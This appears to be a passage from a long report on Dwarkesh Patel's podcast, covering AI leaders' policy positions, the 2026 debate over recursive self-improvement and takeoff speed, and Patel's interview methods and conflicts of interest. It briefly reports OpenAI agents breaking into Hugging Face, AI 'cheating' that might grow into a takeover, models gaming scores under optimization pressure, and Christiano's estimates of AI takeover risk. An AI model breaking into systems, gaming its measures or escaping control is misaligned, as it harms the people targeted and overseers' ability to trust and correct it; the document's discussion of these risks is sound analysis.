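He also wanted releases to benefit Meta. When asked whether he would give away a safe model that had cost $10 billion, he said, "As long as it's helping us then yeah." If outsiders found a way to run Meta's models 10% more cheaply, the company would save billions. Giving away the models cost Meta little because it earned its money from its apps, but he said the decision would be harder if the model itself became the product.

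Patel wished Meta would write down what would stop it from releasing a model, as other labs had. Zuckerberg called this "a fair point" but said fraud and violence needed more attention. Ten months later, in February 2025, Meta published its Frontier AI Framework. The framework committed Meta to withholding any model that would significantly help someone carry out a catastrophic cyberattack or a chemical or biological attack, unless Meta could reduce the risk. Patel had also asked about models that deceive their developers, but the framework did not set a similar limit for them.

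In the 2025 interview, Zuckerberg worried that other companies might stop releasing their weights if Meta stopped. He cited Google's Android, which started as open software and gradually became more closed. That July he wrote that superintelligence would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. This was consistent with what he had told Patel, because his conditions had been loose enough to allow almost any decision.

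### What they asked of governments

In 2023 Amodei thought managing very powerful AI would need "some politically legitimate process" involving governments, developers and the people affected, but he couldn't say what form it should take. He also said Anthropic would support a slowdown, whether companies chose it or the law required it, if training runs costing $10 billion began to carry a serious risk of catastrophe. Hassabis wanted international agreement, ideally through the United Nations.

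By 2026 Amodei had more detailed policy proposals. He wanted laws that made AI companies disclose their risks, followed by stricter rules if evidence of danger grew. He thought the evidence might grow quickly enough to justify passing a law that year requiring companies to block help with biological weapons. He opposed a proposal to ban American states from regulating AI for ten years, because there was no federal plan to replace their laws. He would accept a national standard that overrode state rules.

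Patel worried that state laws would block AI's benefits and miss its real dangers. Tennessee legislators, for example, had proposed making it a crime to train AI to provide emotional support. Amodei called that bill "dumb" but was more concerned about drug regulators, who might be overwhelmed by the number of treatments AI discovered.

Amodei also told Patel that Anthropic was doing everything it could to make revenue grow 20- or 30-fold a year instead of tenfold. This is consistent with his support for a slowdown that applied to everyone, but it shows how little he expected one company to slow down alone.

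### What each had to gain

A forecast of trillions of dollars in revenue helps Anthropic raise money. Warnings about danger may lead to rules that cost the company money, but disclosure laws would cost it less if it already published similar information, and the limits on chip exports that Amodei wanted would hold back Chinese competitors. His admission that a state could steal Anthropic's models is easier to believe, since it could only worry customers and investors.

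Zuckerberg had to justify a different expense. Fortune (2024) reported that Meta expected to spend up to $40 billion that year on infrastructure and other investments, and that some investors couldn't see how free models would earn it back. A gradual future with many kinds of AI suited Meta, whose strength was its apps, and gave it a reason to keep building assistants even if a rival was ahead in automated research.

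Microsoft sells software and computing to businesses, which can plan more easily if AI improves their existing work than if it might soon replace them. In February 2025 Nadella also wanted to limit spending on data centres until revenue was clearer, according to TBPN Digest. When he returned in November for an interview with Dwarkesh Patel and the chip analyst Dylan Patel, he warned that a single technical advance could make data centres obsolete if they were designed around one kind of model, which would be a sensible concern whatever he believed about AGI.

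Nadella had a more direct reason to dislike announcements of AGI. Under Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI at the time, OpenAI's board could decide when the company had reached AGI, and Microsoft would have no rights to technology from that point on. A test based on economic growth would have taken that decision away from OpenAI and probably delayed the declaration by years. He may still be right that growth is the better measure.

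## The turn to recursive self-improvement, August to November 2026

From August 2026, Patel asked his guests whether AI would soon take over AI research and how fast progress would go after that. When he released an essay about continual learning on 7 August, he still expected shortages of chips and expert data to hold back any intelligence explosion, but within three months he had changed his mind.

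### Five years of progress in one

In the episode *Ryan Greenblatt*, released on 11 August, Patel split the case for a fast takeoff into three claims: that computers can check AI research automatically, that automating this research would pack four or five years of progress into one, and that a system with that much extra progress would beat people at any job, even outmanoeuvring Lyndon Johnson in 1940s Texas politics. Greenblatt defended all three, though the four or five years was only his median guess.

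He based the first claim on small experiments. A developer can give a model eight H100 chips, ask it to train something the size of GPT-2 with no limits on what it changes, and score it on how quickly the training finishes. Developers can set many similar tasks, such as training image classifiers or programs that learn by playing a game, and reward the model when its methods work. Patel imagined a GPT-7.5 that became GPT-8 through this training, gained the intuition of an excellent researcher, and then helped to build GPT-9.

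Greenblatt thought AI research might suit this kind of training even better than mathematics does. Mathematicians often can't tell whether they are close to a proof, while someone trying to train a model twice as fast can see when they are halfway there. Separate improvements also tend to add up. He expected skill at small experiments to carry over to the real work fairly well but not amazingly well.

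Patel doubted that AI would come up with the deeper ideas, because it had found counterexamples to famous conjectures but had not invented anything like group theory. His example of a deeper idea was scaling laws, the rules researchers worked out around 2020 for how models improve with size and data. They required a new way of looking at the problem and were useful only in much larger models. Greenblatt replied that machine learning is a shallow subject whose best ideas take minutes to explain. He thought AI mainly lacked a feel for experiments, such as knowing which settings to try. He said models could already match mediocre researchers, but that such researchers don't help much.

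Patel asked why people hadn't made faster progress if intelligence helps research so much. Many had tried to get models to reason in 2022, yet the method worked only after labs had far more chips. Greenblatt said researchers could probably have got interesting results with GPT-3, but bugs and badly chosen settings had got in the way. Extra compute makes up for such mistakes, and he thought a huge supply of skilled labour would too. This is plausible but hard to test, because the labs' staff and computing power grew together.

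They also applied the second claim to past progress. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10^23 calculations to train, and Greenblatt thought Anthropic's Mythos had taken a little over a thousand times as many. To get from GPT-3 to Mythos in a year on the old chips, automated researchers would have to rediscover every improvement in methods since GPT-3, then find another thousandfold gain to make up for the missing hardware. Anson Ho and colleagues have estimated that methods improve about threefold a year, though the estimate is very uncertain. At that rate, the extra gain alone would take more than six years. So without new chips, a year that brings five years of overall AI progress has to bring about ten years of progress in methods.

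Greenblatt's median estimates were about 2030 or 2031 for full automation of AI research and about 2033 for AI that beats people at every job. But he said that once he saw AI research fully automated, he would probably expect AI to beat people at every job within a year. His medians are further apart than that because the wait could also be very long.

Patel concluded that Greenblatt had made "a pretty good case" that such a speed-up was plausible. But he wanted the resulting AI to act as his own advocate in a world too complicated for him to follow, and he doubted that documents like the constitution Anthropic writes for Claude would produce one that did. He and Greenblatt also argued about whether the cheating behind the Hugging Face break-in could grow into a takeover.

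### Who would have the chips

On 25 August Patel interviewed Dylan Patel (no relation), the founder of the chip research firm SemiAnalysis. Dylan Patel said that OpenAI had once lost money whenever it served GPT-4. By 2026 computing cost $10–15 million per megawatt, and Anthropic had earned as much as $50 million per megawatt. About a third of the computing power coming online that year was for OpenAI and Anthropic. The two companies could make more money from a chip than other buyers, so they could pay more for it. According to Dwarkesh Patel's summary of the episode, they were on track to control most of the world's usable computing power within a few years.

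The two also discussed how labs were moving chips from serving customers to research as recursive self-improvement drew nearer. This would ease the bottleneck on experiments only temporarily, because a lab that already uses half its chips for research can at most double that amount without buying more. Nathan Lambert, an AI researcher who writes the newsletter Interconnects, doubted in *Where I stand on RSI* (Lambert, 2026) that labs could afford to keep even a constant share of their growing computing power for research, because they were planning to go public and investors would look hard at their finances.

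### Three researchers who could speak on the record

The guests on 11 September were John Schulman, now chief scientist at Thinking Machines; Beren Millidge, chief technology officer of Zyphra, which develops open-source models; and Charlie O'Neill, who runs model training at Baseten. Patel invited them partly because their companies let them talk about their work.

He asked for the most likely technical reason that the world might not be full of superintelligences in 2036. Millidge said models might excel at everything people test or train them on and still fail to cope with the real world, though he thought this unlikely. Schulman described a cycle in which a new model amazes people, who call it AGI and then find after a month or so that it feels dumb. A model can write far more code than a person without making a researcher 100 times as productive, because the work stalls wherever the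 model has poor judgement or can't check itself. O'Neill wondered how far today's methods are from the best learner that could run on a chip.

Lambert had GPT-6 Astra summarise the forecasts they gave at the end:

| Milestone | O'Neill | Millidge | Schulman |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI does broad white-collar work for a month at a time | 1–2 years | About 3 years | About 1 year for an "okay" version |
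| AI makes AI researchers ten times as productive | 5–10 years | Finds Schulman's figure plausible | About 2 years |
| AI beats top experts at all computer work, including projects lasting years | 5–10 years | About 5 years in areas labs focus on | 3–4 years |

O'Neill expected AI to become a capable office worker years before it greatly sped up research, because researchers would still have to absorb the results and decide which experiment to run next. Someone can therefore expect rapid automation of ordinary jobs and still doubt that an intelligence explosion is close.

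Lambert was surprised by how short these timelines were. He had agreed with most of the first hour and took it to show that current methods solve problems people know how to state but don't generalise well to harder problems in fields where answers can only be partly checked. He considered mathematics the exception, though Patel would soon argue that AI research was another.

### Ten thousand agents and a Millennium Prize problem

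Six days later, Noam Brown of OpenAI came on to discuss the solution the company had just found to the Navier–Stokes problem, the most striking of the year's mathematical results. The problem asks whether the equations for fluid flow always have well-behaved solutions. It is one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each with a $1 million prize. Patel said in his introduction that 10,000 agents had worked on it for 88 hours and produced 130 billion tokens. He calculated that a person thinking full time would need 4,000 years to produce that many, or over 10,000 years at the slower rate of thought that Aschenbrenner had assumed.

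Brown, who had helped create o1, explained that reasoning models do better the longer they think, but that nobody wants to wait three years for an answer. Splitting the work among many agents is faster, as it is with people, but less efficient, because no single agent knows everything the others have found. He said there was not yet very good science on how teams of this size perform. Patel was surprised that the loss of efficiency hadn't been much larger.

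Lambert said the episode made him appreciate how much labs could speed up in the short term by assigning thousands of agents to problems they could measure. He warned against confusing this with recursive self-improvement. Solving an equation does not make the next 10,000 agents any better, whereas working out how to train their successor would.

### The argument of 13 November

Patel wrote in his essay that AI was only a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months, away from matching the best human researchers at AI research. Such AI, he wrote, would make so much progress in a single year that superintelligence would soon follow.

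He started with signs that AI was already speeding up its own development. After three months inside Anthropic, three people from METR had published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which estimated that the pace of progress there on well-specified tasks had roughly doubled, mostly because of AI. At OpenAI, the top tenth of researchers by coding agent use had gone from about $1,000 of use a day at the start of the summer to more than $7,000 by the end of August.

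METR's report is much better evidence than the OpenAI figures, which measure what researchers used rather than what they got out of it. But outsiders can't properly check METR's conclusion, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help others speed up too. The estimate also leaves out work without a clear goal, where Patel's critics expected AI to struggle.

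Mowshowitz thought people should have made many of these revisions months earlier, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their pace of development. He also worried that some were now overreacting by treating superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome.

Progress in mathematics had done more to change Patel's mind. In 2023 models could not reliably add four-digit numbers, and in 2024 they could barely solve any problems from a high-school competition. They reached the gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2025. In 2026 they began solving open problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős, though sceptics suspected that nobody had tried hard to solve them, or that similar solutions were already in print. Models then produced an important result on Navier–Stokes and hundreds of others. Patel had once asked Dario Amodei why models with knowledge of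 so many fields never made discoveries by connecting them, but they were now doing so in mathematics.

The philosopher Toby Ord had pointed out that AI was good at proofs but had shown very little sign of asking powerful questions or opening up new fields. Patel agreed, but noted that AI had solved a Millennium Prize problem without those abilities, and he thought AI research needed them even less. Mathematicians mostly care about a conjecture because trying to settle it may lead to new understanding, so a long list of answers is worth less to them than an idea like topology. An AI company wants a method that makes training cheaper or models smarter, even if no one can explain it. Working through thousands of unglamorous possibilities would therefore be far more valuable in AI research than in mathematics.

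His historical example was the transformer. His friend Sholto Douglas had half finished a blog post arguing that someone could have invented it two years before researchers did in 2017. By then many researchers had already identified attention, which lets a model draw directly on distant parts of a text, as a way to train on more of the text at once and carry information across longer passages. According to Patel, the invention still required persistence and knowledge of neighbouring fields, and AI has both in abundance.

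This is easier to say now that everyone knows which of the many ideas of 2015 were worth combining. But automated researchers could have tried a great many combinations without knowing that in advance. The experiments could also have been small, since Ilya Sutskever had told Patel that none in the original transformer paper used more than 64 chips.

The comparison with mathematics is weakest on how much computing power it takes to check a result. A formal proof needs little, but the only way to check a training method is to train a model with it, and Douglas himself had told Patel in 2024 that a change which helps a small model can harm a large one. If the most valuable discoveries show up only in very large training runs, AI could be as good at research as it is at proofs and still spend most of its time waiting for chips. Patel makes a strong case that AI will soon be able to do much of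 the work of AI research, but his argument that this will fit many years of progress into one is weaker.

### Replies to readers

Eleven days after the essay, Patel answered objections in a conversation with Max Farrens, his general manager, who had helped write the essay. One reader who used AI every day at work said he saw nothing like what Patel described. Patel agreed that models were still worse than people at almost everything, and said that GPT-6 couldn't work as his video editor even though it could solve a Millennium Prize problem.

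Another reader, Cindy Wu, thought Patel had skipped the hardest part, turning a vague aim into a target that can't be gamed. She argued that this is most of the work of building AGI. An AI can improve a score only after someone has defined it, and a model under enough optimization pressure will find a way to raise the score without getting better at what the score was supposed to measure.

Patel answered that good targets already exist. Developers can measure how well a model predicts text it has not seen, which pre-training already tries to improve. They can also test how quickly it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it can solve, or whether a model trained only on text written up to 1700 can work out general relativity.

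A developer who used several such tests would be harder to fool, though enough training on video games could still produce a model that was good at video games and little else. Prediction is hard to use for comparing models trained on different data, a problem Patel ran into when he tried to measure how much improvements in data had contributed to AI progress.

The Dwarkesh Podcast's study *Pretraining progress is mostly data* was his answer to the objection that AI can't automate the collection of good data. He carried it out with Jerry Han, a student at Princeton, and thought the computing cost between tens of thousands of dollars and $100,000. They chose one published recipe for building a model and one public collection of text to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models using different combinations of recipe and collection. Because the training texts differed,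 they compared the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice, and calculated how much less computing a newer recipe or collection needed to reach the same score.

Better data cut the computing needed by a factor of 12, and better model recipes cut it by a factor of 3.7. If these gains were independent, together they would cut it by a factor of about 44. But the study's combined estimate is an efficiency gain of a factor of 1.57 a year, or about 15 over six years. So the gains overlap, or the separate estimates are too high.

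Patel's argument depended on the source of the better data. The 2019 collection contained web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. Later collections covered far more of the internet and used more sophisticated filters, including programs trained to predict which pages would improve a model. Machine-learning researchers made these improvements without expert knowledge of medicine or law, and Greenblatt noted that automated researchers could do the same by testing one filter after another.

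This is a reasonable answer for pre-training, but the study itself lists some large qualifications. Its biggest models used about 30,000 times less computing than GPT-3. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering because they have little capacity to spare for poor text, while large ones may do better with more text of lower quality. Better model designs may have helped mainly by making huge training runs possible, which the experiment couldn't measure. It also left out synthetic data, material written by human experts and reinforcement learning, which has produced much of the progress of the past two years. The study doesn't show that Patel was wrong to worry in August that progress depended on human experts.

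**Whether narrow gains spread.** Patel expected an AI that was good at AI research to produce successors that were good at everything. Researchers had invented the transformer to improve translation, but it also worked for images. They had developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple coding problems, and those models became useful in many other fields. GPT-6 is still narrow compared with a person, but it does nearly everything far better than GPT-3, and he thought automated research could bring another jump of that size within a year.

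The examples show that a good learning method can spread well beyond its first use, but not how much of the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-6 came from such methods. Some of it may have come from years of building practice tasks for one kind of work after another, an approach Patel had complained about in December 2025. If those tasks accounted for much of the jump, automated researchers would have to build such tasks themselves or find a method that didn't need them.

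### Naam's weak loop and Lambert's friction

The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam had accepted by September that AI was helping to improve itself. But in *Where’s the “intelligence explosion”?* (Naam, 2026), he calculated that the feedback loop would have to be roughly five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argued that progress gets harder as it goes on, that keeping up the pace takes exponentially more resources, and that better AI may be needed just to prevent a slowdown. He still expected AI to improve far faster than nearly any other technology.

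If every improvement in AI led directly to another a tenth to a fifth as large, and so on, the whole series would add only 11–25% to the original gain. The total would grow without limit if each improvement were as large as the one before.

Cunningham and colleagues had found a much smaller shortfall, with the loop about three-fifths as strong as it needed to be. Naam also wrote that there was no sign of runaway acceleration. Six weeks later, METR reported that progress at Anthropic had doubled in speed. This counts against his claim but doesn't refute it, because progress could double in speed once and then stay at the new rate, while an explosion requires it to keep accelerating. Naam said that he could be wrong and that the field needed better data.

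Lambert expected what he calls lossy self-improvement, in which AI becomes central to building new models but friction keeps the gains from compounding. He thinks the research that AI can automate is too narrow to overcome the exponentially rising cost of scaling, that adding more agents brings diminishing returns, and that AI can do much less about resource shortages or the politics of building a large model. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* describes how extra agents increasingly lose information and repeat one another's work. It also borrows the "complexity brake" of Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, who argued that each advance in understanding intelligence makes the next one harder.

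Lambert found it plausible that AI would soon make designing and running experiments ten times as fast. He did not expect the same speedup in forming hypotheses or building intuition, because scientists have to understand results and agree on them with colleagues, and he thought people would get only slightly better at that. His argument is strongest while people still direct the research. If AI could choose the next experiment well by itself, a lab might stop waiting for its staff to understand the last one, although it would then give up much of its ability to supervise the work.

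He also thought the competitive culture of San Francisco amplified any fear about AI, and that employees who had been anxious a year earlier were now watching thousands of agents work. But he allowed that the labs might have made frightening discoveries they hadn't published. A breakthrough that required real imagination would change his mind.

Noah Smith, the economist who had published Naam's article, was agnostic about whether an intelligence explosion would happen. In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) doubted that this was the right question for people worried about AI safety to argue about. He had written in his introduction to Naam's piece that the AI of 2040 would look godlike either way.

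### Christiano's case for a pause

Paul Christiano returned to the podcast on 16 November. Since his first appearance he had led AI safety at the US government's AI Safety Institute and had recently joined OpenAI's board, though he spoke as a private citizen. He told Patel there was "maybe a 1/3 chance" of superintelligence within a year if developers didn't slow down. By superintelligence he meant AI that could overthrow the government and that was so much better than people at almost everything that they would have very little chance of controlling it.

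Christiano put the risk of an AI takeover within the year closer to 10% than to 1%, and significantly above 10% if developers went ahead at full speed. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano*, reports that he estimated a 50% chance of a disastrous outcome if developers press ahead as fast as they can. The figures are compatible because the 10% covers only the next year and allows for the possibility that developers will take precautions.

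Christiano wanted the labs to pause further progress on algorithms until they could protect their models' weights and their research secrets. Suppose a lab in the middle of an intelligence explosion sees its models going wrong and wants to stop. If China can steal the weights or the methods, stopping would leave a nearly finished superintelligence to someone who may continue developing it, so the lab would feel it had to keep going. Pausing earlier is safer because there is less to steal, and it gives the lab time to make a later pause possible.

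In 2024, Aschenbrenner had pointed to the same weak security but concluded that America should build up a lead, then use some of it for safety. Christiano's order makes more sense if the explosion could begin within months, since a lead is of no use to a lab that can't keep its secrets. But his plan needs the leading labs to stop together, and someone would have to check that they had, even though a company can hide a new algorithm much more easily than a data centre.

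He had no reliable alignment method to use the time for. He thought that better grading of models' work and fixes for the ways they cheat would help for the next few generations of models, but that no single current approach had better than even odds of keeping superintelligence under control. The hope was that AI systems would find a solution during the intelligence explosion. Yudkowsky had objected to this in 2023, arguing that people couldn't tell a good solution from a merely convincing one.

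### Kokotajlo, Erdil and the figures for 2029 and 2040

Patel expected a debate when he brought Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil together on 27 November, but found that they agreed more than he had thought. They disagreed most about whether an intelligence explosion would produce AI more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put the chance above 50%. Patel summarized Erdil's estimate as around 20%, though in the conversation Erdil said 10–20% over the next three years.

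Kokotajlo thought it slightly more likely than not that AI would fully automate AI research in 2027. He expected progress to speed up greatly after that, and AI's current weaknesses, such as needing far more data than a person does, to disappear fairly quickly. Erdil still doubted that this could happen with a fixed supply of chips and real-world data.

Erdil's median of 2040 for full automation fits with a one-in-five chance of such an explosion within about two years if he sees two quite different ways for the future to go. In one, software improves explosively and does so soon. In the other, AI has to wait for more chips, better robots and experience in many kinds of work, which takes decades. If the explosion would also bring full automation quickly, his forecast looks roughly like this:

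| Period | Chance that full automation arrives |
|---|---|
| Before 2029 | About 20% |
| 2029 to 2040 | About 30% |
| After 2040 | About 50% |

That is nearly 10% a year for the next two years, then about 2.5% a year until 2040. If 2029 begins without an explosion, his median should also move later than 2040, because the most likely time for the fast route would have passed, leaving only the slow one. If full automation took some years after an explosion because someone still had to build the robots, less of the probability would fall before 2029, but the two figures would still be compatible.

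Both men thought that a 20% chance was already enough to require a serious plan, and that nobody had one. They also agreed that if superintelligence was going to need a global treaty, the United States should stop antagonising China. Two years earlier, on the same podcast, Aschenbrenner had instead described a race. The two men disagreed about when to pause: Erdil thought it was too early, while Kokotajlo feared that people would lose control of AI if development continued at full speed. They also disagreed about how well people would be treated by AI systems that far outnumbered and outthought them, and about how reassuring it was that today's models mostly seem nice.

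Kokotajlo predicted superintelligence for 2027, while Erdil predicted that AI that year could beat any video game on Steam, the largest online games shop, and control robots that folded laundry at about human speed. In 2025, Tamay Besiroglu had said he would change his mind if AI could finish an unfamiliar game. Erdil now expected AI to do this within about a year, but his median forecast was still 2040.

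## How the interviews are prepared and how hard they press

Patel has never worked at an AI lab, but he spends much of the podcast asking lab employees how they train their models. In the August 2024 progress update for the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said he studies for two weeks before each interview. Less than half of his to-do list that week was reading or writing, and the rest included selling advertisements and checking edits. In *How I prep for interviews*, Patel (2026) says he studies for about a week. Mercury, which has sponsored the podcast, published the essay.

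### Finding out what to ask

When Patel prepares to interview a historian or a scientist, he reads the guest's books and papers and writes down questions as he goes. Preparing for AI interviews is harder because there is often no textbook. He couldn't easily tell what to read before Ilya Sutskever's 2025 interview, since Sutskever's company doesn't say what it is working on. He built spreadsheets and read papers about radiators to discuss data centres in orbit with Elon Musk. He told Mercury that for Demis Hassabis he would have read most of DeepMind's papers from the past couple of years, and that he had talked to a dozen AI researchers.

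Patel also learns by building things, and he programmed a transformer before first interviewing Sutskever. He makes flashcards because he was dismayed by how much he had forgotten from old interviews, and he questions language models about paragraphs he doesn't understand. In 2024 three friends were tutoring him: Basil Halperin in economics, Kevin Kiningham in computer hardware and Adam Scherlis in physics. They chose the papers and textbook chapters and explained them to him.

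Many of Patel's questions start with friends at the AI labs. In *AMA*, a March 2025 episode, Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken of Anthropic asked him listeners' questions. He said that "all the output from the podcast" came from ideas that they and a couple of others gave him. He was exaggerating, but he described a group chat and frequent meetings, and called these friendships the main reason the podcast improves. A good episode introduces him to experts, who teach him things that make later episodes better.

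After several days of reading for his interview with Richard Sutton, Patel realised that he didn't understand how reinforcement learning changes a neural network. In pre-training, the program can calculate how a small change to each weight would affect the error. In reinforcement learning, the reward comes from outside the network, such as from a game, so the program can't trace it back to the weights in the same way. In the interview, he asked Sutton whether rewards could carry enough information to teach a new employee about a company. Someone who knew only that reinforcement learning "rewards success" would have been unlikely to ask that.

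### Two exchanges

Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, had met Patel at a private conference and liked him. Branwen wrote that Patel prepared thoroughly and did better work than more famous AI interviewers. They talked for several hours in August 2024, then cut and rearranged the conversation into a transcript of more than 15,000 words. Branwen has reason to be grateful to Patel, who also persuaded him to set up a donation page that brought in a six-figure sum over the next few years and helped him move to the Bay Area sooner.

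In one exchange in the transcript, Patel's objections made an answer clearer. He listed findings that seemed to point towards a general theory of intelligence, including the scaling of language models and of primate brains, and asked what the theory would look like. Branwen said that intelligence is a search over Turing machines, idealised computers that each run one program. On this view, there is no master algorithm, and a brain or a model learns a vast number of small programs for particular problems.

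Patel objected that his smart friends seemed to have more general horsepower, not more special tricks. Branwen replied that these friends had more computing power, so they could search through more programs for longer. He added two checkable claims: that no single part of the brain produces general intelligence, and that one can typically extract from a large model a small one that does a particular task equally well.

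Patel then asked why intelligence had taken so long to evolve if it was so useful, a question he had also asked Carl Shulman the year before. Branwen answered that evolution can encode the solution to a stable problem in an animal's genes, which takes fewer resources and is more reliable than if each animal had to learn it.

Branwen began with a slogan and ended by explaining why people differ and when intelligence is worth having. Patel could have pressed further, because a master algorithm that ran throughout the brain wouldn't have a single location either. The published version may make the exchange look sharper than it was, since Branwen later added an example about graphics chips to his reply.

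Patel was much less demanding in the March 2025 episode with Douglas and Bricken. A listener asked which historical figure would be best at running an AI lab. Patel suggested Lyndon Johnson, but when Douglas asked who would be best for the world, Patel struggled to think of a great leader whose moral judgement he trusted. Douglas said the world was lucky with the current heads of the labs, who cared a lot about the moral side. "That's right," Patel replied, adding that this was also why he was sceptical of nationalising AI or a public-private partnership.

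This claim matters because it bears on who should control the technology, and Douglas worked for one of the people he was praising. Patel didn't ask for an example, though he knew of a possible counterexample. Leopold Aschenbrenner had told him nine months earlier that OpenAI gave Aschenbrenner a warning for sending its board a memo about poor security. The episode was light-hearted and Patel was there to answer questions, so it isn't typical of his interviews. But Patel used the claim to support a view on policy, and he would probably have questioned a similar claim about scaling.

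### Friends, investments and sponsors

Douglas, Bricken and Aschenbrenner were Patel's friends before he interviewed them. He thinks this helped, because listeners want to hear the conversation he would have with his guests at dinner. The friendships also mean some of his guests helped form the views he tests on them. In the March 2025 episode, he thanked Aschenbrenner for early support from a foundation Aschenbrenner used to run.

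Patel has also invested in companies whose founders he interviews. Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil (2025) confirmed in *Mechanize, Inc* that the backers of their start-up included Patel, Douglas and Patrick Collison, whose company Stripe published Patel's book. They announced Mechanize on 17 April 2025, the day Patel released his three-hour interview with Besiroglu and Erdil. The Dwarkesh Podcast notes to that episode disclosed his investment. When Reiner Pope, chief executive of the chip start-up MatX, gave a blackboard lecture on the show in 2026, Patel disclosed an investment in MatX too, according to the episode notes on Poddtoppen. He had already put the advertising money from his first Mark Zuckerberg episode into Nvidia.

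It's hard to say which forecasts these investments would favour. Nvidia gains when companies spend more on AI, whatever the reason. Mechanize sells simulated workplaces for training models, so it would do well if models had to practise each kind of work separately, as Patel argued in December 2025. But he spent much of the Mechanize interview disputing the founders' reasons for expecting slow progress.

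Patel's investment could have had more effect on what he didn't ask. Six days after the announcement, Dyos reported in *A tech founder is getting skewered online* that people were attacking the plan to replace all human workers and questioning the integrity of Epoch, the research group Besiroglu had co-founded. Mowshowitz also described, in *You Better Mechanize*, the anger of people who worried about AI safety and disliked the founders' move from Epoch to automating labour. Patel's episode spent five minutes on the founders' own story. None of its thirteen chapter titles mentions displaced workers or Epoch's independence, although the last is "Career advice". Patel's other interviews have similar priorities, so his usual interests could explain these choices just as well as his investment.

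Patel also has ties to AI companies through advertising. In 2024 he said that he accepted only sponsors he thought were great and turned most others down. In September 2026 one sponsor was Grok Bot, an AI agent from Musk's company xAI, and Patel told listeners that his team used the agent to help edit interviews. Grok Bot also sponsored his interview with Noam Brown, a researcher at a rival AI developer. In early 2025 another sponsor was Scale, and Patel noted in the advertisement that it supplied training data to Meta, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. These arrangements are public, and there is no evidence that a sponsor has influenced a question. But an interviewer who recommends an AI company's product has more to lose by investigating that company.

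### The critics

Sophia Brown-Heidenreich, who reviewed *The Scaling Era* for American Affairs in spring 2026, admired the book but called it "a community talking to itself". The book has no interviews with Gary Marcus or Meta's former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, who both think language models are a dead end or close to it. Its main dissenter is François Chollet. She also found little in it for policymakers, such as a debate about export controls or whether federal law should override state AI rules. This criticism fits the book better than the podcast, where Patel questioned Dario Amodei about state laws in February 2026.

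Patel's investment in Mechanize had been public for almost a year when Brown-Heidenreich wrongly argued that he had no financial conflicts because he had never worked for an AI lab. Her stronger point was that he rarely raises controversial subjects, even with founders who are in the news. She thought this was why they trusted him enough to think aloud.

Kyle Paoletta was harsher in Columbia Journalism Review's *Autonomous agents*, which counted Patel's show among several podcasts made by and for AI insiders. Paoletta thought Patel described the technology with "wide-eyed wonder". After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, politicians from both parties called for investigations and legal action, but Patel was more interested in the technical details. He compared the agents' makeshift message board to the army that Philip of Macedon built and Alexander the Great inherited.

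The criticism is right about the law but understates Patel's interest in the danger. He devoted an episode with Ajeya Cotra to the incident, argued with Ryan Greenblatt about whether such behaviour could lead to a takeover, and talked with Brown, who works at OpenAI, about the incident and alignment for about 21 minutes. Patel is also more independent than some of the hosts Paoletta grouped him with. OpenAI owns *TBPN*, and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz produces *The a16z Show*.

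Patel had given his reasons before either article appeared. In 2024 he wrote that podcasters tend to drift towards subjects they can discuss without learning much, such as the culture war and corrupt institutions, and that he wanted to avoid this. In March 2025 he said that he wanted people to understand the arguments about AI but was wary of pushing for particular actions because it was easy to be wrong. He had just changed his mind about an intelligence explosion after talking to people from Epoch. These are good reasons not to campaign, but they don't explain why he should avoid asking a company what it did, which he could find out without having a policy of his own.

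Gavin Leech, Patel's co-author, answered some of the book's critics on the Goodreads page for the Stripe Press edition. The book said that language models completed half the characters in Google's code, which one reader called hype because engineers accepted only 37% of the suggestions. Leech admitted that Google's sentence was unclear but said that its graph supported the book. A reviewer for the AI Policy Bulletin complained that the book didn't define its terms, and Leech replied that it contained 140 definitions. His replies on that page did not address the complaint about the choice of guests.

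### Who gets invited and what they are asked

Patel chooses guests by asking whether he would enjoy spending a week or two on their work. He turns down many influential people, partly because fame has little to do with how popular an episode becomes. He regrets waiting too long to invite some older scholars, such as the political scientist James Scott, who died before Patel wrote to him. In 2024 he reminded himself to find a way to interview Robert Caro, and he had done so by November 2026, when *What Robert Caro Has Learned About Power* (2026) recommended the interview.

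This way of choosing favours subjects Patel finds intellectually exciting. The table covers the ten guests in the five AI conversations he released between 11 August and 13 November 2026 and the two that followed later that month. It groups them by their main work at the time, but Paul Christiano has his own row because he had joined OpenAI's board.

| Type of guest | Number | Names |
|---|---|---|
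| Works at a company that trains AI models | 5 | Schulman, Millidge, O'Neill, Brown, Erdil |
| Works on AI safety or forecasting elsewhere | 3 | Greenblatt, Cotra, Kokotajlo |
| Sits on an AI company's board | 1 | Christiano |
| Analyses the chip industry | 1 | Dylan Patel |

None of them was a lawyer, a union representative or a serving official. The period was short, recursive self-improvement was the main news in AI at the time, and Patel had discussed the economics of AGI with Alex Imas and Philip Trammell in June. He has also written about labour, but mostly about who will own the machines once they can do everything. He has given much less time to people who are losing work now or have already been harmed by AI.

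Patel varies how hard he presses these guests. He had Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil argue with each other, whereas Mowshowitz thought the Christiano episode was, more than usual, a chance for the guest to deliver an urgent message. Mowshowitz approved because he considered the message more important than any commentary on it. But a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year is the kind of claim that most needs testing.

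Technical questions are good for finding out what a forecast depends on. Patel's questions to Besiroglu, for instance, showed that Besiroglu's doubts about a fast takeoff rested partly on a long timeline. A reporter investigating Mechanize would probably not have asked about that. Instead, they would have looked for contracts, former colleagues and people affected by the company's plans, and might have found out whether the founders' work at Epoch had been independent.

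An interview with one person is a poor way to establish what happened inside a company. Aschenbrenner described his dismissal from OpenAI at length, but Patel could not verify the account through questioning alone. He would have needed documents and OpenAI's side of the story.

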